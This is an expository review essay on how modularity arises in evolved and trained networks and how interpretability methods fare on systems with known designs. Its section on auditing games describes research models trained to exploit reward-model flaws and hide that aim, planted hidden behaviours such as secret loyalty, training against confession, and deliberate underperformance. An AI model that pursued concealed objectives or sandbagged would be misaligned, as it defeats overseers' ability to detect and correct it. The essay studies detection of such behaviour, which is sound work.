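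*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review, reports that randomly varying goals did not produce modules. Modularly varying goals also made evolution faster than a fixed goal did, especially on harder tasks. In the logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time evolution needed under a fixed goal, so a task that took 100 times as long had a speed-up about 25 times as large.

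### Why switching could favour modules

The 2009 model by Kashtan and colleagues is simple enough to solve by hand. A system turns a list of inputs $v$ into a list of outputs $Av$, where the entry $a_{ij}$ of the table $A$ is the strength with which input $j$ affects output $i$. Its fitness is

$$F(A)=F_0-\lVert Av-u\rVert^2-\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2$$

where $u$ is the desired output and $\varepsilon$ is a small cost for strong links.

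Suppose a system has two inputs and two outputs, and its first goal is to turn $(1,1)$ into $(1,1)$. The first output is correct whenever $a_{11}+a_{12}=1$. A modular system would use only the first input for this output, with $a_{11}=1$ and $a_{12}=0$, which incurs a penalty of $\varepsilon$. Setting both links to ½ halves the penalty, so a fixed goal favours a system in which every output depends on every input.

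Now suppose the goal alternates with a second one, to turn $(1,-1)$ into $(1,-1)$. This requires $a_{11}-a_{12}=1$. On a graph of $a_{11}$ against $a_{12}$, each goal is a line, and the lines cross only at $(1,0)$, the modular solution. Each switch moves the system towards the other line, so it soon reaches the crossing. The same reasoning applies to the second output.

This also explains the speed-up. Under one goal, the system reaches the line quickly but then moves slowly along it to the point with the smallest penalty, taking a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. With two goals, no flat direction remains, so the system avoids this slow stage. If the switching stops, the system drifts back along the line and the modules disappear, again over a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

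Kashtan and colleagues found that the best system is also modular when the goals switch so fast that selection acts on their average. Modularity in the model therefore depends on both goals shaping the system, but they need not do so one at a time.

Switching between the model's two goals produces a modular system because the goals were chosen so that a modular system satisfies both, so the model doesn't show that variety in general produces modules. If the system that satisfies both goals is not modular, switching leads to it just as quickly. If no system satisfies both, as usually happens with random goals in larger versions of the model, the system moves back and forth and does neither task well. Nobody knows how often natural environments switch between goals that share a modular solution, or whether they switch fast enough to produce modules.

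### Charging for connections

The model penalizes strong links, so spreading a job over many weak ones reduces the penalty. A penalty on the number of links would instead favor using fewer. The modular table has two links and the tangled one has four, so under that penalty modules might evolve even with a fixed goal.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this idea on the retina task. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, with the fixed goal of reporting whether both objects were present. In 50 runs, selection favoured only a higher share of correct answers over all 256 possible patterns. In another 50, it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. To make performance matter more, the program took this cost into account only a quarter of the time.

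| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q of the best networks | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different modules | never | 56% of runs |
| One node answers for the left half and another for the right, both perfectly | never | 39% of runs |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "at least one" | 65 | 3 |

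Penalizing connections made the networks better at the task as well as more modular. Clune and colleagues' map of good solutions helps explain this. It included networks that performed perfectly at every level of modularity, so selection for performance alone doesn't favor modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest penalties were all highly modular, and the penalty pushed the populations towards them.

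Several controls support this explanation. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, and so did shuffling the positions of the inputs. Replacing the cost with a random number did not produce modules, nor did making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one.

Q doesn't reliably indicate whether a network divides its task into subtasks. Even with the connection cost, 44% of the runs did not separate the left inputs from the right ones. Clune and colleagues also tested a task without subtasks, in which networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on. The cost still raised Q, though less than on the retina task. Pressure for short wiring can therefore create groups that don't correspond to subtasks.

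Connection costs are plausible in brains, where long nerve fibres take up space and use energy. Clune and colleagues suggest possible costs in gene networks too, such as the limited room for binding sites next to a gene, but leave establishing them to later work. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) notes other proposed causes of modularity, including a need to stop different patterns of activity from interfering with one another, and noise in the way genes produce traits. Causes of modularity can act together. On the retina task, combining a connection cost with switching goals gave higher modularity than either did alone.

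### A replication that found no modules

In 2022, Callum McDougall, Avery and Lucius Bushnaq tried to replicate the 2005 retina experiment but could not. Their networks evolved without separate modules whether the goals switched or stayed fixed. They varied the mutation rate, the population size and the method of choosing parents, but got the same result.

They did not repeat the logic circuit experiment, and they replaced the original selection scheme with simpler ones because they thought such details should not matter if the effect was as general as Kashtan and Alon had suggested. So the failure doesn't show that the 2005 result was wrong, but it suggests that switching goals produces modules less reliably than the original experiment implied.

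In the 2013 experiments, however, Clune and colleagues did get modular networks on the retina task with switching goals and no connection cost. At the best switching rate, these were about as modular as networks evolved with a connection cost under a fixed goal. The effect was weaker when the goal switched too slowly. Clune and colleagues used essentially the same mutations as Kashtan and Alon, with connection strengths limited to four whole numbers. A detail of this kind may determine whether a search finds the modular networks, but nobody has shown which one.

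McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq offered another explanation. A modular network can adapt to many changes by altering one module. But if the goal only ever switches between the same two tasks, a non-modular network might need even fewer alterations for that switch. Selection over many switches would then favour the non-modular network. They compared this with overfitting, in which a system learns the exact test it has seen instead of the subject. Their remedy was to draw goals at random from a large set with the same subtasks, and never to show a network the same goal twice.

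The two-input model can't test this conjecture because only one solution satisfies both goals, so no non-modular solution can satisfy them by chance. A real network has many more adjustable numbers than the task requires, so it may well have such non-modular solutions. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq also allowed for the possibility that their search could not find the modular solutions.

### Clusters in networks trained by gradient descent

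Neural networks trained by gradient descent are usually much larger than the ones in these simulations, so the same causes may not produce modules in them.

Daniel Filan and his colleagues looked for clusters in trained networks in 2021. They divided the neurons into groups and added up, over all groups, the weight of the connections that leave a group as a share of all the connection weight its neurons have:

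$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_s\frac{\text{weight leaving group } s}{\text{total weight at the neurons of group } s}$$

A low score means the clusters are well separated. Trained networks were typically more clustered than networks with random starting weights. That difference could simply reflect the sizes of the weights that training produces, so a comparison with random networks that have the same distribution of weights is more informative. The trained networks were often, but not always, more clustered than these too. Gradient descent therefore tends to arrange weights into groups somewhat, even when clustering isn't an explicit goal of training. The score doesn't measure whether the groups have separate functions.

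Training on several tasks may be one cause of modularity. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, reviews studies in which networks trained on many tasks became more modular, and suggests that the work on varying goals may explain why. These networks learn their tasks together rather than alternating between them, but the 2009 model also predicts modules in that case, provided the tasks share suitable parts.

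Connection costs also carry over to gradient descent. In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark gave each neuron a position in space and added the length of its connections to the loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{task loss}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

The distance between two neurons is $d_{ij}$, the weight of the connection between them is $w_{ij}$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. During training, the method also swaps the positions of neurons when this shortens the wiring. On simple tasks, such as calculating a formula, the resulting modules were visible in a drawing of the network. Salatiello describes the networks as having sparse streams of information while reusing useful features. Weight-sparse transformers apply a related idea to language models by forcing most weights to zero.

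This may not hold in general. In 1992 Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan found that a preference for short connections made networks more modular, but according to Clune and colleagues, a later study using other learning algorithms did not reproduce the effect.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The strongest case that gradient descent produces tangled networks comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next 15. A small neural network drew each image by computing each pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. An algorithm called NEAT mutated and combined the networks, which started small and gained neurons and connections over the generations.

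These networks are unusually easy to inspect. The picture shows the network's output for every possible input, and a similar picture can show the activity of each neuron inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used these pictures to compare an evolved network that draws a skull with a trained one. They first converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same output. They then gave a copy of that network random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, the two skulls looked identical.

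The neurons in the two networks behave differently. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 of its neurons compute anything new, and the others pass results on. In the trained network, the neurons show a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the picture becomes symmetrical only in the output layer.

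Kumar and colleagues then changed single weights gradually and watched how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In a network that draws an apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing weights mostly distorted the whole picture.

The trained kind of organisation is called a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do a job that one could do, such as drawing both halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because features that should vary independently, such as an apple's size and its stem, change together. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate.

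This is a different standard from Q. Separate mechanisms for left and right count as a success on the retina task, because the objects on the two sides are different, but as a fracture in the skull, because the two sides are nearly the same. Q would not show whether a network's well-separated clusters all do the same job.

### Did evolution make the difference?

Kumar and colleagues tested some ways the comparison could mislead. The trained network might look disorganised only because it stores features in combinations of neurons instead of single ones, so they redrew its activity along the combinations that vary most. It looked only slightly more orderly. When they changed weights along random combinations, the evolved skull still varied sensibly and the trained one still lost its shape. Networks trained with a standard mathematical function, instead of the several unusual ones that the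 evolved networks mix, were also disorganised. Kumar and colleagues chose the published sweeps to show both kinds of network at their best, and released all the others.

The result still rests on three pictures, all of which people had picked from thousands as successes. Each network also learned only one picture, so it was not rewarded for learning that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether it would form a unified representation of them, but did not run that experiment.

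Evolution can also produce needlessly complex networks when it has a fixed target, so the comparison should not be read as one between evolution and gradient descent. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT, the algorithm behind Picbreeder, to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images, with no people choosing. The resulting networks were much more bloated than the originals, which had evolved as people chose whatever interested them, and used more neurons and connections for the same picture.

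The skull's history suggests why. Its ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, and they also had something like a face before then. Later generations inherited these regularities and built on them. People also tend to keep breeding pictures whose offspring vary in interesting ways, which favours networks that still produce a sensible picture after a mutation. In that respect Picbreeder resembles selection under varying goals, although nobody planned the goals or the parts they share.

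Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem as the trained skull. In one of their examples, GPT-3, an early language model, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 may have had one general way of adding, or may only have had separate ways that covered more cases. We can't tell which from its behaviour alone, just as we can't tell which skull is a patchwork by looking at the two.

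### Getting tidier networks from gradient descent

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) suggests that gradient descent can find more orderly networks with guidance. Do, Shah and colleagues trained networks on Picbreeder images, then repeatedly removed neurons whose activity closely matched that of another neuron in the same layer, retraining after each round. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer and more symmetrical patterns.

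Each picture also had a best number of layers, and networks a few layers shallower or deeper were less orderly. Pictures with more detail tended to need more layers. Pruning to the same size by three standard methods did not help, so it matters which connections are left as well as how many.

Do and colleagues measured order by changing each weight slightly and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. Their score is the share of weights that pass this test. The score is convenient, but networks that tolerate changes score higher, and even a weight with no effect would pass. Kumar and colleagues had used a more demanding standard, looking for weights that change the picture in a meaningful way.

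In November 2026, some of the researchers behind the skull comparison reported a method that changes the training itself. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network alongside the main one. The second network has to squeeze the main network's activity through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstruct it, which is possible only if the activity is regular. The main network minimises

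$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the reconstruction error and $\lambda(t)$ starts at zero and rises, so that the main network can begin learning its task first. The second network learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular parts, when the aim is to make the main network give them up.

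With this addition, a network trained by gradient descent drew a butterfly using neurons whose patterns followed the butterfly's shape much better than before. That improvement was judged by eye, but a second experiment counted training steps. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to divide whole numbers modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Such networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. In a typical pair of runs, the network trained with the added term could solve new problems after about a twelfth as many steps as one trained with a standard method that keeps weights small. Each step takes more computation, however, because there are two networks to train.

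Kumar and colleagues had suggested that an open-ended search like Picbreeder's might be needed to get tidy networks. The new method weakens that suggestion because it uses ordinary gradient descent towards a fixed target. But a network can have regular activity without having separate parts. Kumar and colleagues pointed out that the most compressed description of a skull might have no separate control for its mouth.

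Tidiness may have practical benefits even when two networks perform equally well. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, and Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether tidier networks lose less. In their simplest experiment, networks calculate $y=|x|$, the size of a number without its sign. Someone who builds such a network by hand can write it as

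$$y=k\,\bigl[\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)\bigr]$$

with $k=1$, so a single weight sets the slope on both sides. The researchers trained networks towards a different slope using only positive values of $x$, then back to the original, and repeated the cycle many times. They then checked the negative values, which the networks had not seen since the start. Hand-built networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and evolved Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage on images.

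The advantage depends on what the network has to learn next. If the new slope is too far from the old one, gradient descent can break the symmetry even though a symmetrical solution exists. If the new data are not symmetrical, the shared weight hinders learning. Clune and colleagues' modular networks likewise adapted quickly to a new goal that had the same subtasks as the old one, so their speed is little evidence of how well they would adapt to a goal that divides the retina differently.

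## Do the methods of analysis give right answers when the design is known?

Thompson's first guess about how his tone detector worked fitted what he knew in 1997, but later measurements ruled it out. When nobody understands a system, a wrong explanation that fits the data looks as good as a right one. Researchers can therefore test their methods on a system whose workings they already know. If a method gives an empty or misleading answer there, a similar answer about a cell or a neural network deserves less trust.

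### A broken radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik used this strategy in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), where he imagined his colleagues trying to repair a transistor radio. The radio has about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway. The biologists know only that it is supposed to play music.

The biologists buy many identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot metal particles at the radios, and see what stops the music. One laboratory finds that the radio needs a long metal object, and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds radios that play without it but need a graphite object, which it names the Really Important Component. The laboratories argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. An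 engineer would probably recognise the objects as two aerials for different wavebands, but the biologists could do all these experiments correctly without learning that.

Their catalogue of parts would help them find a burnt-out component, which would look different from the same component in a working radio. But it would not help if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because a part's settings don't show in its appearance or connections. Cells have many settings like these, including the ratio that determines whether a feed-forward loop filters out short signals.

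Lazebnik blamed biology's lack of a formal language. Biologists' diagrams typically put the protein of interest in the middle and connect it to the others with arrows. Engineers' diagrams follow fixed rules and include quantities, so any engineer can recognise an amplifier and calculate what the circuit will do. Lazebnik rejected some colleagues' objection that cells were too complex for this, because a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. He also expected a formal description to show biologists what to measure, though other colleagues thought they knew too little to write one.

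The failure of von Dassow's first model of the fly embryo supports Lazebnik's second reply, because it revealed that links were missing. But the right language isn't always enough. The logic diagram of the tone detector left out whatever measured the pulse. Lazebnik's radio stayed broken, partly because he had lost its circuit diagram.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Lazebnik only imagined his experiment. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a similar one by applying standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. A nearly identical version ran an early Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected. From this map they built a simulation that gives the voltage on every wire and runs the original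 games.

Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and either changes a number in one of its small internal stores, called registers, or exchanges data with the outside. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead towards this description.

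The researchers chose three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them. To test the effect of damage, the researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the system still drew the game's first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
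| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| One game fails | 186 | 5% |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor in the last row is specifically for *Donkey Kong* or *Space Invaders*, even if only one game fails without it, because the games are different programs running on the same chip. Suppose that one transistor helps to carry a 1 from one column of a sum to the next. If only *Donkey Kong* needs that carry before its first frame, only *Donkey Kong* fails without the transistor. But the transistor does the same job in any program that needs the carry. A fourth game might need it too, and *Pitfall* might need it a minute later.

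Disabling parts therefore produced only a list of the parts that matter for starting three games. Such a list is the lowest grade of understanding. Clamping cells in Thompson's circuit also showed which cells mattered but not what they did.

### Patterns that explain little

Analysing the processor's wiring and activity gave results that looked much like findings about brains. An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into several types by their connections, although they are all physically the same type. The groups had some meaning, since one contained the transistors that store data in time with the clock, but they did not reveal how the processor works.

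Neuroscientists often measure how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording treated a transistor's switch from off to on as a firing, and compared every transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels. They knew that the five transistors shown in their paper had no direct role in setting brightness, and thought the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

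They also looked for transistors that switched at the same time. Most pairs in a sample of 64 showed little or no correlation, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination of weak correlation between pairs and strong overall coordination.

Another method tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

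Finally, the researchers tried to reduce the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying signals. If $X$ is a table with one row per transistor and one column per moment, the method looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

$$X\approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a signal that varies over time, and $W$ shows how strongly each transistor follows it. Jonas and Kording used six of these signals and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six matched the two phases of the processor's clock, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These were real discoveries about the chip, but they didn't show what it calculates. Without the 25 known signals, it would have been much harder to tell what the six meant.

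### Were the games to blame?

Starting a video game uses many parts of a processor at once, so it is a poor way to isolate any of them. Jonas and Kording accept this, and write that disabling transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. But they add that neuroscientists have the same problem, since even a simple task in an animal involves attention, perception and movement together.

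Jonas and Kording also used a very crude measure of damage, recording only whether a picture appeared. When Davidson's group blocked a sea urchin gene, they measured the effect on many other genes. Jonas and Kording's result is therefore stronger evidence against removing parts and recording only a yes-or-no outcome than against removing parts in general.

A processor also differs from a brain in that a small team designed it, its transistors have far fewer inputs than neurons, and it does not behave randomly. Jonas and Kording argue that many of these differences make the chip easier to analyse, especially as they could observe and change anything in the simulation. But removing parts could be more informative in a brain, because brain regions are more specialised than the parts of a processor. In small nervous systems, losing a single neuron can markedly change behaviour. A general-purpose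 processor is an extreme case, in which the same circuits serve every program. Language models are similar in that the same weights serve every task, so it makes sense to test the methods on neural networks directly.

### Networks built from a known program

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their examples calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are the letter x. If $w_i$ is the symbol in position $i$, the answer at position $t$ is

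$$f_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbf{1}[w_i=\text{x}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks every x and an attention head in the next averages the marks. A researcher can then check whether a method of analysis finds these two steps.

These networks are unrealistically tidy, because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own place. Trained networks often use superposition, storing more features in a layer than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several features. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training them to represent the same variables in fewer dimensions. The network that counts x's needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14. But a network that sorts numbers changed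 its method under compression. It still sorted almost perfectly, but seemed to represent each number's destination as a quantity instead of using a separate slot for each possible position. The program no longer described the network exactly, even though the researchers had designed the training to preserve the program.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a way to train more realistic networks while controlling what they do inside. They run a network on an input $b$, but replace the activity of one component with the activity it would have on another input, $s$. If the component does its assigned step, the output should change exactly as the program's output does when the same intermediate value is replaced. An earlier training method already rewarded this match, but components outside the plan could still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty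 for that:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\bigl(y_b,\;M(b;\,V\leftarrow s)\bigr)$$

Here $V$ is a component with no assigned step, $y_b$ is the correct answer for $b$, and $M(b;V\leftarrow s)$ is the network's output after the swap. The penalty is low only if swapping $V$ leaves the answer correct.

They made 86 networks in this way and used 16 of them to compare five automatic methods for finding a circuit, the part of a network that does a task. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, was among the best. It clearly beat subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had traced by hand, had found little difference between the two. A quick method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

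The quick method may have done poorly partly because the way the test networks were made gave them unusually small gradients. The networks are also tiny, and each does only one task. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method, and the same standard seems right for these networks. A method that finds a six-part circuit might still fail in a language model with thousands of overlapping circuits.

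### Finding features in a network that has learned nothing

Another test uses a network that researchers know has learned nothing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity of a layer as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each item corresponds to one feature the main network uses. They usually have a language model describe each item from examples of text that activate it, then score the description by how well it predicts which other text will activate the item. Many of the items found in trained language models look meaningful.

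*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random numbers in place of the trained weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

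A random network can produce describable features because text itself has a simple structure. Most words are rare, and even a random network responds to each one consistently. A feature that is active only at the word "harbour" can be described correctly, but the network did not have to learn anything to produce it. A high score therefore shows that a description predicts a feature's activity, not that training created the feature or that the network uses it.

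In trained networks, however, items in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few words. The gap in scores was also larger for small models, and other researchers had found clear differences from random networks in single-layer models and in models trained on chess games. The result therefore shows that a common way of grading sparse autoencoders can fail to distinguish a learned feature from a property of the text, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing real. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks.

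### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

Even a method that passes these tests may not give a unique answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as

$$x\oplus y=(x\lor y)\land\lnot(x\land y)=(x\land\lnot y)\lor(\lnot x\land y)$$

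The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

Working in the other direction, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that could be carrying them out. To test a match, they changed a value in the algorithm and the corresponding activity in the network, then checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

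Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but using more than four gates did not clearly reduce it further.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so two explanations could disagree in few cases. A language model receives far more varied inputs, which could rule out many more candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but think that anyone who relies on this difference should show why the problem would disappear. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

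The deletion test is also lenient, because a circuit can pass by doing the task alone even if the whole network doesn't normally rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's activity and justify anything it leaves out. However, the test for algorithm matches was already stricter than the deletion test, and 159 still passed it.

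Several explanations of a network may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and predict the same results. But two explanations of a network that make the same predictions for every tested input might make different ones for a new input, which matters if the aim is to set bounds on the network's behaviour.

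### Searching for a planted objective

An auditing game tests an entire investigation instead of a single method. One group trains a language model to have a hidden objective or habit, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks and his colleagues ran such a game in 2025. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) explains that they trained their model with a flawed reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They gave the model the objective of exploiting such flaws and trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective.

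That result shows that people can sometimes uncover a hidden objective, but four teams and one model are too few to show how much each technique contributed. People also can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Later researchers replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat a game many times with different tools.

In these newer games, looking inside the model has usually added little to what good questioning reveals. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent could talk to each model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

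| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose first words a second AI model chooses | 51.6% |
| Changing internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The five tools that read or changed internal activity helped the agent most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, the five tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, while the text-continuation tool raised it to 86.6%. With the stronger training, the five tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate on average.

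The internal tools did help with some behaviours. One set of models had a hidden bias against regulating AI. In one version, the agent found this bias in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. It did better still with two of the questioning tools, finding the bias in 15 of 16 attempts with each. Sometimes an internal tool pointed to the right topic but the agent did not identify the behaviour, so a better investigator might get more from the same tools.

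Results also vary with what researchers plant. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a test on clinical models with hidden biases. All three internal tools helped an agent find biases about race, but one of them, steering, made the agent worse at finding biases about age.

An internal tool may also seem useful only because the investigator questioned the model poorly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request only if logging is off and the risk is above 70. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some explained it falsely, and others were not trained to explain it. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

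The most that an internal tool can add depends on what it reveals beyond the other evidence. If $D$ is the set of observed decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the decision on a new case $X$, then the best possible gain in accuracy satisfies

$$0\le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^*(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

The term $I$ measures how much information the tool's output adds about the new decision, beyond the rest of the evidence. If a truthful explanation already gives the whole rule, $I$ is zero and the tool can't help.

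When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that examines their internals. When they didn't, methods that use gradients to measure how strongly each input affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts were in the input, not which ones the model used to decide.

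None of these newer tests measured the value of searching a model's training data. The agents in *AuditBench* and *Pando* had no such data, so we can't tell from their results how internal analysis compares with searching it. Questioning alone can also fail, as it did in another game from 2025 that Sheshadri and colleagues mention. Investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

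Planted behaviours may make tools that examine a model's internals look better than they are, because training a model on one narrow habit can leave traces that are easy to read. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied odd behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's model Gemma usually said that a short piece of code would pick random numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The code labelled its two inputs "max" and "min" but did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those labels, and in 1 of 30 when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

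Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They knew the right answer because they had tried the edit. Three tools for reading internal activity did not improve the investigator's predictions, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games. The tools often picked up both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. One tool's output included an explicit statement of cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The researchers did not let the investigator change the model's activity or its input, because that could have revealed the answer. In practice, someone with access to Gemma could change the labels and run it again to find out whether they caused the mistake.

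## How much of a trained neural network has been explained?

Karvonen and colleagues' tools rarely showed what caused Gemma's mistake. But researchers have traced causes from input to output in much smaller networks, most thoroughly in ones trained to add two numbers modulo a prime. These networks learn a single task, and a computer can run them on every possible input, so they should be among the easiest trained networks to explain.

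### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo $p$ wraps around after $p-1$, so 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add modulo 113. It had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised those pairs early and learned to add the others much later.

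The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle, and of the angle for $b$, and combines them with the school identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and a similar one for the sine. This amounts to turning through the first angle and then through the second. Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score:

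$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only if $c$ is the right answer. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
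| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
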